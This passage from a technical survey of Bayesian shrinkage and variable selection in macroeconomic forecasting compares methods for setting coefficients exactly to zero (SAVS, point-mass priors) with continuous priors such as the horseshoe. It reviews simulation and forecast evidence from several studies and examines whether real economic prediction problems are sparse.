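Researchers can standardise the outcome to a variance of 1 so that the result doesn't depend on the original units. But the error variance is then one minus R², so the rule becomes stricter as the model fits better. With 200 observations, the cutoff is 2.7 standard errors if R² is 0.2 and 7.6 if R² is 0.9. That could be a disadvantage for slow-moving economic series, whose own past values explain most of their variation.

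A small change to the penalty would remove the problem. Hauzenberger and colleagues write it in the general form

κⱼ = λ / |β̂ⱼ|^ζ,

where λ = 1 and ζ = 2 give SAVS, and ζ = 1 gives the weighted penalty of Hahn and Carvalho. With ζ = 1 and λ proportional to σ², the cutoff would be the same number of standard errors in any units. With ζ = 2 and standardised predictors, λ would have to be proportional to σ³.

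### How accurately SAVS selects

Ray and Bhattacharya tested SAVS in 90 simulated settings with 1,000 data sets each. The settings had 100 or 200 observations, 500 to 5,000 predictors and five or ten non-zero coefficients. They compared SAVS with three penalty methods, including SCAD, and with S5, which searches for the single most probable model. Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect selection and about 0 for random guessing. SAVS ranked first or second on this measure in 86 of the 90 settings, and in 73 on how often it found exactly the right model.

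S5, the other Bayesian method, sometimes did better than SAVS. With 500 independent predictors, 200 observations and ten non-zero coefficients, S5 found exactly the right model in 96% of data sets and SAVS in 64%. When neighbouring predictors had a correlation of 0.9, SAVS did better but still found only 55% of the relevant predictors, compared with 40% for S5.

The simulations did not test SAVS on non-zero effects near its cutoff, where it should do worst. Every non-zero coefficient was at least 0.75 in size, while the cutoff was 0.171 with 200 observations and 0.215 with 100. The smallest true effect was therefore at least three times the cutoff, and at least five standard errors from zero when the predictors were independent. The results show only that SAVS can separate large effects from zeros.

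Ray and Bhattacharya also applied SAVS and S5 to 22,575 gene-expression measurements from 60 mice, to explain the levels of three enzymes. Across the three enzymes, SAVS selected five genes and S5 selected six, with only one in common. Which genes matter is unknown, but with so many candidates and so few mice, a short list from either method is not a reliable guide to them.

### One sparse model or many

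Hahn and Carvalho, like Ray and Bhattacharya, sparsify the posterior mean, which gives a single set of coefficients with no measure of uncertainty. These coefficients are enough for a point forecast, but a density forecast also requires their spread.

Woody, Carvalho and Murray (2019), in *Model interpretation through lower-dimensional posterior summarization*, keep that spread by projecting the full posterior onto the chosen model. If X_S holds the predictors in the chosen model, each posterior draw β becomes

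γ = (X_S′X_S)⁻¹ X_S′Xβ,

which is the least-squares fit of the chosen predictors to the draw's fitted values. Suppose two predictors have a correlation of 0.9, one draw gives them coefficients of 0.20 and 0.10, and the chosen model has only the first. The projected coefficient is 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.29, so the first predictor takes over most of the second one's effect. Repeating this for every draw gives a distribution for each retained coefficient. *Lower-dimensional posterior density and cluster summaries for overparameterized Bayesian models* (2025) extends the approach to density estimation and clustering.

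The projected draws show how uncertain the coefficients are within the selected model, but not how uncertain the selection itself is. Every draw uses the same predictors, even if some were barely selected and others barely excluded.

Huber and colleagues instead apply SAVS to every posterior draw separately, an extension that Ray and Bhattacharya had suggested but not tried. A coefficient may be zero in some draws and non-zero in others, so the forecast averages over different sets of predictors. Huber and colleagues compare this to averaging over models, and use the share of draws in which a coefficient is non-zero as its inclusion probability.

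That share can differ greatly from the inclusion probability under a point-mass prior. The table gives the share for the running example, with SAVS applied to each draw under a Gaussian prior with variance 0.02 (standard deviation 0.14). Its other columns give the inclusion probabilities under two of the earlier point-mass priors.

| Least-squares estimate | Share of non-zero draws after SAVS | Point mass, q = 0.5, slab 0.14 | Point mass, q = 0.1, slab 0.5 |
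|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2% | 35% | 2% |
| 0.20 | 43% | 92% | 44% |
| 0.30 | 86% | 99.8% | 99% |

The slab in the middle column is the same distribution as the Gaussian prior, but its inclusion probabilities are much higher. The closer match with the last column is a coincidence of the units and would disappear if the researcher rescaled the outcome and the priors together.

Sparsifying each draw greatly reduces the uncertainty about small coefficients. For the estimate of 0.05, the standard deviation falls from 0.063 to about 0.01. For the estimate of 0.30, however, it rises from 0.063 to 0.097, and the mean falls from 0.24 to 0.15, because about 14% of the draws become zero and SAVS shrinks the rest. The method therefore works best when there are many irrelevant coefficients and the relevant ones are well above the cutoff.

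### Why the sparsified draws are not an exact posterior

Many of the sparsified draws are exactly zero, so they cannot come from the posterior under the original continuous prior. They come instead from the exact posterior of the SAVS formula's output when the formula is applied to the true coefficients. Huber and colleagues call their procedure an approximate sampler, and Hauzenberger and colleagues refer to an approximate posterior.

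The procedure does not reproduce the posterior from a point-mass prior either, because SAVS only compares each draw with a cutoff. Widening the prior can even have opposite effects in the two methods. A wider slab makes an exact zero more probable, as the earlier calculations showed, whereas a wider Gaussian prior followed by SAVS makes it less probable because weaker shrinkage leaves more draws above the cutoff. For the estimate of 0.05, the share of non-zero draws rises from 2% to about 4.5% as the Gaussian prior becomes flat.

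SAVS can make a density forecast too narrow because it leaves any underestimate of the error variance σ² in place. Each draw of σ² comes from a model that still includes every predictor, and SAVS changes the coefficients without drawing σ² again. Hauzenberger and colleagues also sparsify the covariances between the errors of different equations, but setting a covariance to zero does not correct a variance that is too small.

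## Forecast tests of shrinkage with and without exact zeros

The most direct test of exact zeros is to forecast from a model's posterior draws under a continuous shrinkage prior, then sparsify the same draws and forecast again. Any change in accuracy comes from the sparsification. Huber et al. and Hauzenberger et al. both ran this test, first on simulated data and then on US macroeconomic series, using SAVS to sparsify every draw. Exact zeros helped most in large models with weak priors. They often affected point and density forecasts differently, and a better continuous prior sometimes achieved much of the same gain.

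### Simulated regressions with drifting coefficients

Huber and colleagues simulated regressions with 5, 15 or 30 predictors and 250 or 400 observations. Each predictor had two parameters, a starting coefficient and the standard deviation of that coefficient's random changes, and they set 30%, 70% or 90% of these parameters to zero. They generated 100 data sets for each design and estimated the model with five continuous shrinkage priors and one nearly flat prior. The table gives the mean absolute error of the estimated coefficients, multiplied by 100, for 30 predictors and 400 observations.

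| Prior | 90% zeros: before SAVS | After | 70% zeros: before | After | 30% zeros: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly flat | 1.78 | 0.63 | 4.73 | 3.73 | 13.71 | 13.33 |
| Bayesian lasso | 1.47 | 0.60 | 3.71 | 2.69 | 12.29 | 11.83 |
| Dirichlet–Laplace | 1.36 | 0.75 | 3.43 | 2.79 | 12.48 | 13.27 |
| Normal-gamma | 1.32 | 0.89 | 4.06 | 3.92 | 13.50 | 13.22 |
| Continuous spike and slab | 1.43 | 0.78 | 2.27 | 1.76 | 11.68 | 12.06 |
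| Horseshoe | 0.52 | 0.44 | 2.64 | 2.38 | 12.39 | 12.17 |

Across all sample sizes and numbers of predictors, SAVS reduced the error of the five shrinkage priors in all 30 comparisons with 90% zeros and in 25 of 30 with 70% zeros. With 30% zeros, it reduced the error in only 7 of 30, but never increased it by more than about 8%.

The choice of prior affected the error about as much as exact zeros did. In the sparsest data in the table, the horseshoe had a lower error without SAVS than any other prior had with it. This did not hold with 250 observations, where SAVS lowered the horseshoe's error only from 1.72 to 1.59, while the Dirichlet–Laplace prior had an error of 0.79.

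With 30 predictors, SAVS found more than 97% of the true zeros under every shrinkage prior when 90% of the parameters were zero, and 73% to 79% when 30% were zero. These rates don't count the non-zero parameters that SAVS wrongly removed. The errors are also for point estimates only, so the simulations did not test whether removing leftover uncertainty improves a density forecast.

### US forecasts with 3 to 20 series

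Huber and colleagues forecast US GDP, inflation and the federal funds rate, the overnight interest rate that the US central bank steers. They used quarterly data from 1959 to 2017 and VARs with two lags, drifting coefficients and stochastic volatility (error variances that change over time). The largest model had 20 series and 820 drifting coefficients, plus the terms that link the errors of different equations.

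The description of the test is inconsistent in three places. The forecasts start in the first quarter of 1997 in the text, which gives 84 quarters, but in the fourth quarter in the results table, which gives 81. The middle model has eight series in the text and seven in the table. The benchmark is a VAR with constant coefficients and a Dirichlet–Laplace prior, but only the table specifies that it is the large version. The table is probably right, because the three-series models have about half the benchmark's error for GDP, which would be remarkable if the benchmark also had only three series. These discrepancies don't affect a comparison of one model before and after SAVS, since both errors are divided by the same benchmark error.

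The next table gives the horseshoe's results for forecasts one quarter ahead. An error below 1 or a log score above 0 is better than the benchmark's.

| Series | Target | Relative error before SAVS | After | Log score before SAVS | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | GDP | 0.522 | 0.532 | 0.200 | 0.222 |
| 3 | Inflation | 0.864 | 0.902 | 0.125 | 0.085 |
| 3 | Interest rate | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.547 | 0.604 |
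| 7 or 8 | GDP | 0.618 | 0.489 | 0.140 | 0.277 |
| 7 or 8 | Inflation | 0.862 | 0.902 | 0.137 | 0.089 |
| 7 or 8 | Interest rate | 0.819 | 0.783 | 0.552 | 0.646 |
| 20 | GDP | 0.844 | 0.530 | −0.003 | 0.214 |
| 20 | Inflation | 1.018 | 0.952 | 0.062 | 0.030 |
| 20 | Interest rate | 1.209 | 1.036 | 0.200 | 0.516 |

SAVS cut the GDP forecast error by 37% in the 20-series model but raised it slightly in the three-series model. This fits the argument that the harm from irrelevant coefficients grows with their number. Huber and colleagues write that SAVS improved the two larger models in almost every case, but in the middle model it raised the inflation error under all five priors, and three of those increases were significant at the 10% level.

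If the benchmark is the same for all model sizes, the errors in the table can also be compared across sizes. The 20-series model with SAVS had a larger error for each target than the three-series model without it. A forecaster using the horseshoe for point forecasts one quarter ahead could therefore have done at least as well by leaving out the other 17 series. The middle model is better evidence for sparsification, because its errors of 0.489 for GDP and 0.783 for the interest rate were lower than any from the three-series horseshoe.

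Four quarters ahead, in the 20-series model with the horseshoe, SAVS raised the GDP error from 0.497 to 0.542 but improved the log score from 0.188 to 0.560. Because the point forecast got worse, the better score must come from the width or shape of the density. If two normal forecasts had the same mean and one was correct, a gap of 0.37 would mean that the other's variance was about 4.6 times too large. This is the clearest sign in either study that leftover uncertainty can spoil a forecast, and it appears where theory would predict it, in a large model with drifting coefficients and a longer horizon.

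### Simulated VARs with constant coefficients

Hauzenberger and colleagues simulated VARs with five lags, 3, 10 or 30 series, and 80 or 240 observations. About 10%, 60% or 90% of the coefficients were zero. They started from a Minnesota prior and set its tightness to the value that made the data most probable. The table shows the error in the coefficients after SAVS divided by the error before it, averaged over 150 data sets. These results are for 240 observations and the standard SAVS penalty (λ = 1).

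| Series | 90% zeros | 60% zeros | 10% zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.413 | 0.611 | 0.865 |
| 10 | 0.382 | 0.665 | 0.960 |
| 30 | 0.442 | 0.779 | 1.086 |

SAVS more than halved the error in the sparse data at every model size. In the dense data with 30 series, it raised the error by 9%, while a penalty a hundred times smaller lowered the error by 5%, so the standard penalty was too strong there. The gain did not grow with the number of series, but the designs are hard to compare because the larger models also had smaller non-zero coefficients.

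Even in the dense data, many coefficients were close to zero. With 30 series, the non-zero coefficients had a standard deviation of 0.1 at the first lag and 0.02 at the fifth, except for those on each series' own first lag, which were larger. This may explain why SAVS could help even when only 10% of the coefficients were exactly zero.

The test also gave SAVS an advantage unrelated to exact zeros. Hauzenberger and colleagues exempted each series' own first lag from the penalty and penalized the lags of other series more heavily. This suited the simulated data, because they had added 0.25 to each own first-lag coefficient. The conjugate Minnesota prior has to treat own and other lags alike. Part of the improvement may therefore come from designing the penalty around which coefficients were likely to be large.

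Sparsifying every draw gave the same point estimates, to three decimals, as sparsifying the posterior median once, so the extra work can improve only the density forecast. A VAR with stochastic search variable selection, which uses a continuous spike, did worse than SAVS in most designs. With 30 series, 80 observations and 90% zeros, its error was 57% higher than the Minnesota prior's. Hauzenberger and colleagues suspect that its sampler failed to move properly between models.

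### US forecasts with up to 165 series

Hauzenberger and colleagues then forecast US GDP, consumer price inflation and the federal funds rate for the 116 quarters from 1990 to 2018. They used revised data, which forecasters at the time would not have had. Their VARs had five lags and 3, 21 or 165 series, so each equation in the largest model had 826 coefficients. For this model they tried three levels of prior tightness.

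The table shows some of the results for forecasts one quarter ahead. The benchmark is the three-series VAR without SAVS. Errors are relative to the benchmark, and log scores are the total gain or loss over all quarters.

| Model | GDP error | Inflation error | Interest-rate error | GDP score | Inflation score | Interest-rate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 series, λ = 1 | 1.004 | 1.011 | 0.736 | 1.5 | −5.0 | 9.8 |
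| 21 series, no SAVS | 0.844 | 1.112 | 1.216 | 17.4 | −2.3 | 6.8 |
| 21 series, λ = 0.1 | 0.837 | 1.098 | 0.817 | 19.2 | −6.6 | 18.9 |
| 165 series, loosest prior, no SAVS | 0.921 | 1.042 | 1.222 | 11.7 | −9.2 | 11.4 |
| 165 series, loosest prior, λ = 1 | 1.036 | 1.094 | 0.806 | −2.7 | −71.8 | 32.7 |
| 165 series, tightest prior, no SAVS | 0.854 | 1.068 | 0.876 | 10.8 | −4.7 | 3.6 |
| 165 series, tightest prior, λ = 1 | 1.025 | 1.085 | 0.851 | 1.0 | −17.3 | 8.8 |

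For GDP, SAVS with a small penalty slightly improved the 21-series model, but the standard penalty made the 165-series model worse. For inflation, neither larger model beat the three-series model, with or without SAVS. Only the interest-rate forecasts improved clearly. At one and two years ahead, point forecasts differed little. A statistical procedure that discards clearly inferior models kept 26 to 33 of the 33 models, depending on the target and horizon.

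The interest-rate gain partly reflects the period studied. US rates were close to zero for years after the financial crisis, and Hauzenberger and colleagues say the gain arose mainly because a model with most of its coefficients at zero predicted a rate near zero, while the unsparsified models did not. The three-series model supports their explanation, because SAVS cut its interest-rate error by 26% even though each equation has only 16 coefficients, too few for much leftover uncertainty to build up. The gain might have been smaller in a period when rates moved more.

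The density forecasts were more favourable to SAVS in the 21-series model, and the benefit was again greater at longer horizons. With λ = 0.1, the model's joint log score for the three targets rose from 20.0 to 30.0, or about 0.09 per quarter. With larger penalties, the score rose from 7.9 to 23.5 one year ahead and from −1.7 to 18.3 two years ahead.

The 165-series model with the loosest prior had the best interest-rate densities and some of the worst inflation densities. Both results probably have the same cause. The model is likely to underestimate its error variance, and SAVS removes coefficient uncertainty, so the forecast density becomes very narrow. A narrow density suits an interest rate that hardly moves, but not inflation. Under the tightest prior, where overfitting should be milder, SAVS worsened the inflation score much less.

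Hauzenberger and colleagues recommend a λ of 0.01 or 0.1 for forecasts one quarter ahead and 0.5 or 1 for longer horizons. They chose these values using the same quarters on which they judged the forecasts. A forecaster in 1990 would have had to guess, so the best scores above somewhat overstate what SAVS could have achieved in practice.

### Recessions

Both studies found that sparsified density forecasts did worse in recessions. Huber and colleagues tracked the difference in joint log scores between the horseshoe model with and without SAVS. In the larger models, the difference moved in favor of the sparsified version during expansions and partly reversed in recessions. Point forecasts don't explain the reversal, because in 2008 and 2009 the sparsified version's squared errors rose slightly less than the unsparsified version's in the two larger models. Hauzenberger and colleagues found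 a similar pattern, with a pronounced drop for the sparsified 165-series model during the financial crisis.

The problem was the variance of the forecasts. In the running example, uncertainty about 100 irrelevant coefficients raises the predictive variance from 1 to 1.17. The narrower forecast, with variance 1, scores 0.08 better if the outcome is exactly as predicted, but 0.57 worse if the outcome is three standard deviations away. If all the predictors are also two standard deviations from their means, as may happen in a crisis, the wider forecast's variance is 1.67 and the narrower one scores 1.54 worse.

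The wider forecast may still have misstated the uncertainty. If errors are normal with a variance of 1, an outcome three or more standard deviations away should occur about once in 370 quarters, so a narrow forecast would rarely score badly because of one. Such outcomes are more common in recessions. The VARs of Hauzenberger and colleagues have a constant error variance, so the remaining coefficient uncertainty may have compensated for the lack of changing volatility in the model. Stochastic volatility should reduce the problem, but it did not remove it for Huber and colleagues, perhaps because the estimated variance rises only after large shocks begin. An error distribution with heavier tails would address this more directly than keeping irrelevant predictors.

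### Sparse and dense priors without exact zeros

Gruber and Kastner (2023), in *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs*, compared a wider range of priors, none of which produces exact zeros. They call a prior sparse if its draws contain a few large coefficients and many tiny ones. To rank the priors they used the Hoyer measure, which for k coefficients is

H = (√k − Σ|βⱼ| / √(Σβⱼ²)) / (√k − 1).

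The sparsity measure is 0 if all the coefficients are the same size and 1 if only one is non-zero. In the running example, five coefficients of 0.30 and 95 zeros give 0.86, while 100 draws from a normal distribution give about 0.22.

For vectors of 1,000 coefficients, the average was 0.21 under the Minnesota prior and 0.89 under the horseshoe. Averages under the other priors depended heavily on their settings. Under the Dirichlet–Laplace prior, for example, the average was 0.51 with one setting and 0.99 with another. Gruber and Kastner rank the priors from sparse to dense as Dirichlet–Laplace, R2-D2, normal-gamma, continuous spike and slab, horseshoe and Minnesota, with Minnesota clearly the densest. That order holds for the sparser settings, but with the other settings the horseshoe is the sparsest.

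They also gave each group of coefficients its own common scale in the global-local priors. At each lag, a series' own lags form one group and the lags of other series form another. With separate scales, they could then estimate from the data whether own lags matter more, which the Minnesota prior traditionally assumes.

In simulations with 20 series, the grouped horseshoe had the lowest error in six of nine designs. With 200 observations and 90% of the cross-series coefficients at zero, a Minnesota prior with scales estimated from the data had 2.3 times the grouped horseshoe's error. In dense data with the same number of observations, the Minnesota prior was better by only about 5%. The grouped horseshoe was therefore the safer choice when the degree of sparsity was unknown.

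The forecasting test used 21 US series from 1959 to early 2020, with forecasts made one quarter ahead from 1980 onwards. The table gives each prior's total log score for all 21 series at its best number of lags, relative to a traditional Minnesota prior with four lags.

| Prior | Lags | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped horseshoe | 4 | 54.3 |
| Grouped R2-D2 | 2 | 44.4 |
| Grouped normal-gamma | 2 | 37.6 |
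| Grouped Dirichlet–Laplace | 2 | 36.9 |
| Ordinary Dirichlet–Laplace | 3 | 24.5 |
| Minnesota with learned scales | 4 | 18.5 |
| Ordinary horseshoe | 3 | −7.1 |
| Continuous spike and slab | 2 | −29.2 |

The grouped horseshoe did best of all, but the ordinary horseshoe did worse than the much denser Minnesota prior, so the results do not follow the ranking from sparse to dense. Grouping coefficients that belong together helped more than using a generally sparser prior.

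Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, the Minnesota prior with learned scales was very competitive, and among the sparser priors only the grouped horseshoe performed about as well. After the crisis, the grouped global-local priors performed best by a wide margin.

Cross, Hou and Poon (2020) had earlier compared global-local priors with Minnesota priors in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Bayesian VARs*. According to Gruber and Kastner, Cross and colleagues too found that a Minnesota prior forecasts better when its scales are estimated from the data. Huber and colleagues cite the comparison as further evidence for dense models.

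Newer work with machine learning has not settled the matter. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025) forecast the distribution of changes in US unemployment from 130 predictors, using linear models and neural networks. They found shrinkage essential, but every model had a ridge-type penalty. They tested no sparse models because they saw neither strong theoretical reasons nor empirical evidence for using them in forecasting. They cite a 2008 comparison in which the lasso forecast about as well as ridge regression, though the predictors it selected were unstable.

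### Averaging over sparse and dense priors

Since no prior won throughout, Gruber and Kastner also combined them by dynamic model averaging. Each model i has a weight w, which they update every quarter in proportion to

wᵢ,ₜ ∝ (wᵢ,ₜ₋₁)^0.99 × pᵢ(yₜ),

where pᵢ(yₜ) is the density that the model gave to the actual outcome. With an exponent of 1 this would be ordinary Bayesian model averaging. The exponent of 0.99 makes old results count for less, so a forecast from ten years ago has about two thirds of the influence of the latest one.

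The combined forecast averaged over models with the two Minnesota priors and four grouped global-local priors, each with one to five lags. Until the end of the 2000s, most of the weight moved back and forth between the Minnesota prior with learned scales and the grouped horseshoe. From 2010 to 2015, nearly all of it went to the grouped R2-D2 prior with two lags, and later it was split about equally between that prior and the grouped horseshoe. The combined forecast's total score was almost never worse than that of any single model.

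With 21 series, the method mostly switches between models instead of blending them, because a lead of three log points multiplies a model's weight by about 20, and a model can gain that lead in a few quarters. When Gruber and Kastner based the weights only on GDP, consumer prices and the federal funds rate, the weights were more even. The Dirichlet–Laplace prior then received the largest weights after 2010, although it had hardly any weight when all 21 series were used. The best prior therefore depends on the variables a forecaster cares about as well as on the period.

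### Exact zeros or stronger shrinkage

SAVS may improve forecasts because exact zeros are valuable, or only because the original prior shrank too little. Hauzenberger and colleagues partly test this by varying the tightness of the prior in the 165-series model. With the loosest prior, SAVS reduced the relative interest-rate error from 1.222 to 0.806. Tightening the prior instead, without any exact zeros, achieved more than four fifths of that improvement, reducing the error to 0.876. For GDP, the tightest prior without SAVS had an error of 0.854, lower than any sparsified version of the 165-series model. Weak shrinkage therefore explains much of the gain from SAVS in these point forecasts.

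Stronger shrinkage alone does not explain why SAVS improved the density forecasts of the interest rate. Tightening the prior lowered the log score from 11.4 to 3.6, while SAVS raised it to 32.7. A tighter prior could not produce the very narrow densities that suited a rate stuck near zero.

The prior can also be too weak in only one part of the model. In Gruber and Kastner's tests with four lags, grouping the coefficients raised the horseshoe's log score from −39.4 to 54.3. An ordinary horseshoe uses one common scale to shrink both the many unimportant cross-series lags and the few important own lags. Huber and colleagues describe this kind of prior, so SAVS may have corrected a fault that a better-structured continuous prior would not have had.

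The gains may also come from how the models treat the errors' covariances. Gruber and Kastner used a horseshoe prior for the terms that link the errors of different equations. Replacing it with a nearly flat prior lowered the score of the grouped horseshoe with four lags by about 72 log points, more than its lead over the traditional Minnesota prior. Both SAVS studies sparsified these terms as well as the coefficients, and their forecast results do not separate the effect of one from the other.

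Follett and Yu (2017), in *Achieving Parsimony in Bayesian VARs with the Horseshoe Prior*, compared a prior that has a true point mass against the horseshoe and other continuous priors, using a VAR with eight US series, four lags and stochastic volatility. They forecast one quarter ahead from the second quarter of 1999 to the end of 2010. They count 50 quarters, but this period has 47. The table gives the root mean squared error relative to least squares.

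| Prior | Average over eight series | GDP | GDP deflator | One-year interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horseshoe | 0.834 | 0.873 | 0.820 | 0.594 |
| Point mass and normal slab | 0.857 | 0.854 | 0.905 | 0.633 |
| Laplace | 0.901 | 0.899 | 0.836 | 0.696 |
| Student's t | 0.917 | 0.900 | 0.866 | 0.707 |
| Ridge | 0.934 | 0.947 | 0.871 | 0.726 |

The ridge prior is the same normal distribution as the slab, so the difference between 0.934 and 0.857 is the effect of adding the point mass. But this distribution has a variance of 9 for standardised data, so wide that it barely shrinks the coefficients. The point mass therefore made up for the lack of shrinkage. The horseshoe did slightly better on average without any exact zeros, and it had the lowest error for six of the eight series. In simulations, its sampler also took about a twentieth of the time.

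The comparison by Follett and Yu covers only a fairly small model and point forecasts, for which exact zeros should in theory have little advantage over a good continuous prior. The better evidence for exact zeros is still the 20-series model of Huber and colleagues, whose density forecasts of GDP a year ahead improved while the point forecasts got worse. But a grouped continuous prior might have narrowed the densities as much. Finding out would require scoring density forecasts from a grouped horseshoe, with and without SAVS, and from a point-mass prior with a sensible slab, which none of these studies did.

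## Whether real prediction problems are sparse

The value of exact zeros depends partly on how often real prediction problems are sparse, which researchers dispute. *The L-test* (2025), which proposes a significance test for sparse regressions, says that systems in science and engineering are often sparse, because only a few of the many possible predictors meaningfully affect the outcome. Giannone and colleagues argue that economic theory gives no general reason to expect sparsity, so forecasters should use small models only when the statistical evidence for them is strong. They found such evidence in one of the six well-known economic data sets they examined.

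The dispute involves three separate questions: how many predictors matter, which ones they are, and whether leaving out the rest improves forecasts. For example, all 100 predictors in a model may have non-zero coefficients, even though a forecaster could drop 95 of them while losing almost no accuracy.

### A prior that allows for sparse and dense models

Giannone and colleagues used the spike-and-slab prior described earlier and estimated both q, the share of predictors to include, and γ², which controls the shrinkage of those included. Both therefore needed priors of their own. For q they chose a uniform prior between 0 and 1. A sensible prior for γ² is hard to choose directly, so they put a uniform prior on

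R² = qkγ² / (qkγ² + 1),

where k is the number of predictors, each with a variance of 1. This is roughly the share of the outcome's variation that the predictors explain, so the prior means the same thing for a small model as for a large one.

In the running example, with 100 predictors and an R² of 0.2, qkγ² must equal 0.25. If q is 1, γ is 0.05, which gives 100 small coefficients. If q is 0.05, γ is 0.22, which gives about five fairly large ones. Under the prior, both explain the same amount of variation, and the data determine which is more plausible.

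A test without adjustable shrinkage would be biased towards sparsity. Suppose the slab had a fixed standard deviation of 0.5. Each included predictor would then explain a variance of 0.25 on average, and all 100 together would explain 25, or 96% of the total. If the predictors really explain 20%, only models with about one predictor would imply that share, even if all 100 coefficients are really 0.05. Ridge regression has the opposite bias, because it fixes q at 1 and so assumes a dense model.

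### Simulations with a known answer

Giannone and colleagues checked whether their method could recover the true share of non-zero coefficients. They simulated data sets with 100 predictors and 200 observations, in which neighbouring predictors had a correlation of 0.75. Either 5, 10 or all 100 coefficients were non-zero, and the predictors explained 5%, 25% or 50% of the variation in the outcome. They generated 100 data sets for each of the nine combinations.

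When the predictors explained 25% or 50% of the variance, the most probable value of q was usually close to its true value, in both sparse and dense data. When they explained only 5%, it was usually near zero, whatever its true value. The method is therefore more likely to overstate sparsity than density when the predictors are weak. A lasso with a standard theoretical penalty was reasonably accurate only when the data were sparse and easy to predict. When all 100 predictors mattered, the lasso set far too many coefficients to zero.

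The results were similar when the non-zero coefficients were uniformly distributed and the errors had heavy tails and a changing variance. To find a case where the method fails, Giannone and colleagues made a few relevant predictors equal to common factors that also drove all the irrelevant ones. When the predictors explained 25% of the variation, the method often indicated a dense model, although the true one was sparse. They doubt this is an error, because a combination of the irrelevant predictors could replace the relevant ones almost perfectly.

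### Six economic data sets

The table lists the six data sets and the values of q that the posterior favours.

| Outcome | Possible predictors | Observations | Most probable share included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of US industrial production | 130 | 659 months | about 23% |
| Economic growth of countries, 1960–1985 | 60 | 90 countries | 100% |
| Return on US shares above the Treasury bill rate | 16 | 68 years | 100%, but barely informative |
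| Returns on individual US shares | 144 | about 1.4 million | intermediate |
| Murder rates in US states | 285 | 576 state-years | close to zero |
| Court rulings on government takings of property | 138 | 312 circuit-years | 100% |

Only the murder data clearly favour a sparse model, though even there it is uncertain which predictors belong in it. The square of income was in the model in 65% of posterior draws, another predictor in about 10%, and the rest much less often.

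The posterior for industrial production most favoured models with about 30 of the 130 predictors, but it did not identify which 30. Different draws contained different sets, and no predictor was consistently absent. Giannone and colleagues suggest that many of the series carry similar information, so one can replace another, much as genes did in the cancer data described earlier. They call the common belief in a small, identifiable set of predictors an "illusion of sparsity".

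They also looked at the inclusion probabilities for each value of q separately, and some predictors stood out more clearly when q was very low. A researcher who insists on a small model will therefore see a clearer pattern than the data support. Theorems about finding the true predictors do not settle whether real prediction problems are sparse, partly because they generally assume that the true model is small.

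Research on asset prices gives similar results. In *The Co-Pricing Factor Zoo*, Dickerson, Julliard and Mueller (2026) looked for the risk factors that explain average returns on both corporate bonds and shares. They considered 18 quadrillion models, one for each subset of 54 factors. Only a handful of factors had high inclusion probabilities, but it took dozens to capture the risks that investors are paid for. An average over all models explained returns better than any small model, and leaving out the most probable factors made it only slightly worse. A prior that imposed sparsity did worse than their main prior, though it still beat the small models from earlier research. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that many factors are noisy measures of the same underlying risks. So even when only a few predictors have high inclusion probabilities, the others may still be useful.

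### Forecasts from small and large models

With a uniform prior on q, every model size s is equally probable before the data come in. Its posterior probability is then proportional to the likelihood, which is a product of one-step predictive densities:

p(s | y) ∝ p(y | s) = ∏ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, s).

The logarithm of this product is a total log score, so a model size with a high posterior probability would have given good density forecasts of each observation from the ones before it.

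Giannone and colleagues confirmed this by repeatedly estimating the models on part of each data set and forecasting the rest. Averaging over models of all sizes generally beat averaging over models with at most five or ten predictors, except in the murder data. The single most probable model with up to five or ten predictors typically did worse still. They also tried many versions of the lasso and of stepwise selection, which adds predictors one at a time. These beat the average over models of all sizes in only a few cases, and only slightly.

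Some individual models forecast much better than the full average, but a forecaster could have identified them only in hindsight. The full average's squared error was 25% higher than the best single model's for industrial production, 45% higher for the court rulings, and only 0.03% higher for individual share returns. Even a perfect selection method would gain less than these gaps suggest, because the best model in hindsight partly fits the noise in the test data.

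The comparison favours dense models less than it may appear to. The winning method has a point mass at zero, so its draws can leave out many predictors, and models with about 30 predictors scored better than the full model with 130 when forecasting industrial production. The results are evidence against committing to one small model, but they provide little evidence about exact zeros in general, and the tests did not include the horseshoe or another global-local prior. The log scores are also somewhat unfair to the lasso and stepwise methods, whose densities ignored uncertainty about which predictors to include. The point forecasts are not affected by this and led to much the same conclusion.

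The results fit the simulations of Abadie and Kasy, in which ridge did best when effects were spread smoothly around zero. They also fit Gruber and Kastner's finding that the best prior for a vector autoregression changed over time.

### Heavier tails and random predictors

Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, argue that the prior makes the data look dense. They reanalysed all the data sets except the one on individual share returns. Some predictors had inclusion probabilities near one half, but when they were included, their coefficients were spread tightly and evenly around zero. An economist looking at those coefficients would probably have dropped the predictors.

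Their first experiment added two predictors of pure random noise to each data set.

| Data set | Inclusion probability of the two random predictors |
|---|---|
| Murder rates | 2% and 4% |
| Industrial production | 12% and 21% |
| Court rulings | 20% and 19% |
| Countries' economic growth | 56% and 55% |
| Return on US shares | 71% and 48% |

The running example shows how numbers like those in the last two rows can arise. With q = 0.5 and a slab standard deviation of 0.05, a predictor whose least-squares estimate is exactly zero still has an inclusion probability of 45%. A coefficient drawn from so narrow a slab is nearly always tiny, and we cannot distinguish a tiny coefficient from zero using the data. With a slab standard deviation of 0.5, the probability falls to 12%. A high inclusion probability may therefore mean merely that including the predictor does no harm. The share-return data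 barely changed the uniform prior on q, whose mean is 50%, so inclusion probabilities around one half are unsurprising.

The court data give some support to the original conclusion. Under the normal slab, 106 of the 138 real predictors had inclusion probabilities above 50%, while the random ones had probabilities of about 20%. This suggests many of the real predictors carried some information. But Fava and Lopes generated only one pair of random predictors for each data set, so the exact figures depend on chance.

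The second experiment replaced the normal slab with a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails. With four degrees of freedom, the heaviest tails tested, only 7 of the 130 predictors of industrial production had inclusion probabilities above 50%. For the court rulings, the number above 50% fell from 106 to 30, and for the return on US shares, only 2 of 16 predictors stayed above it. The murder data looked sparse under every slab.

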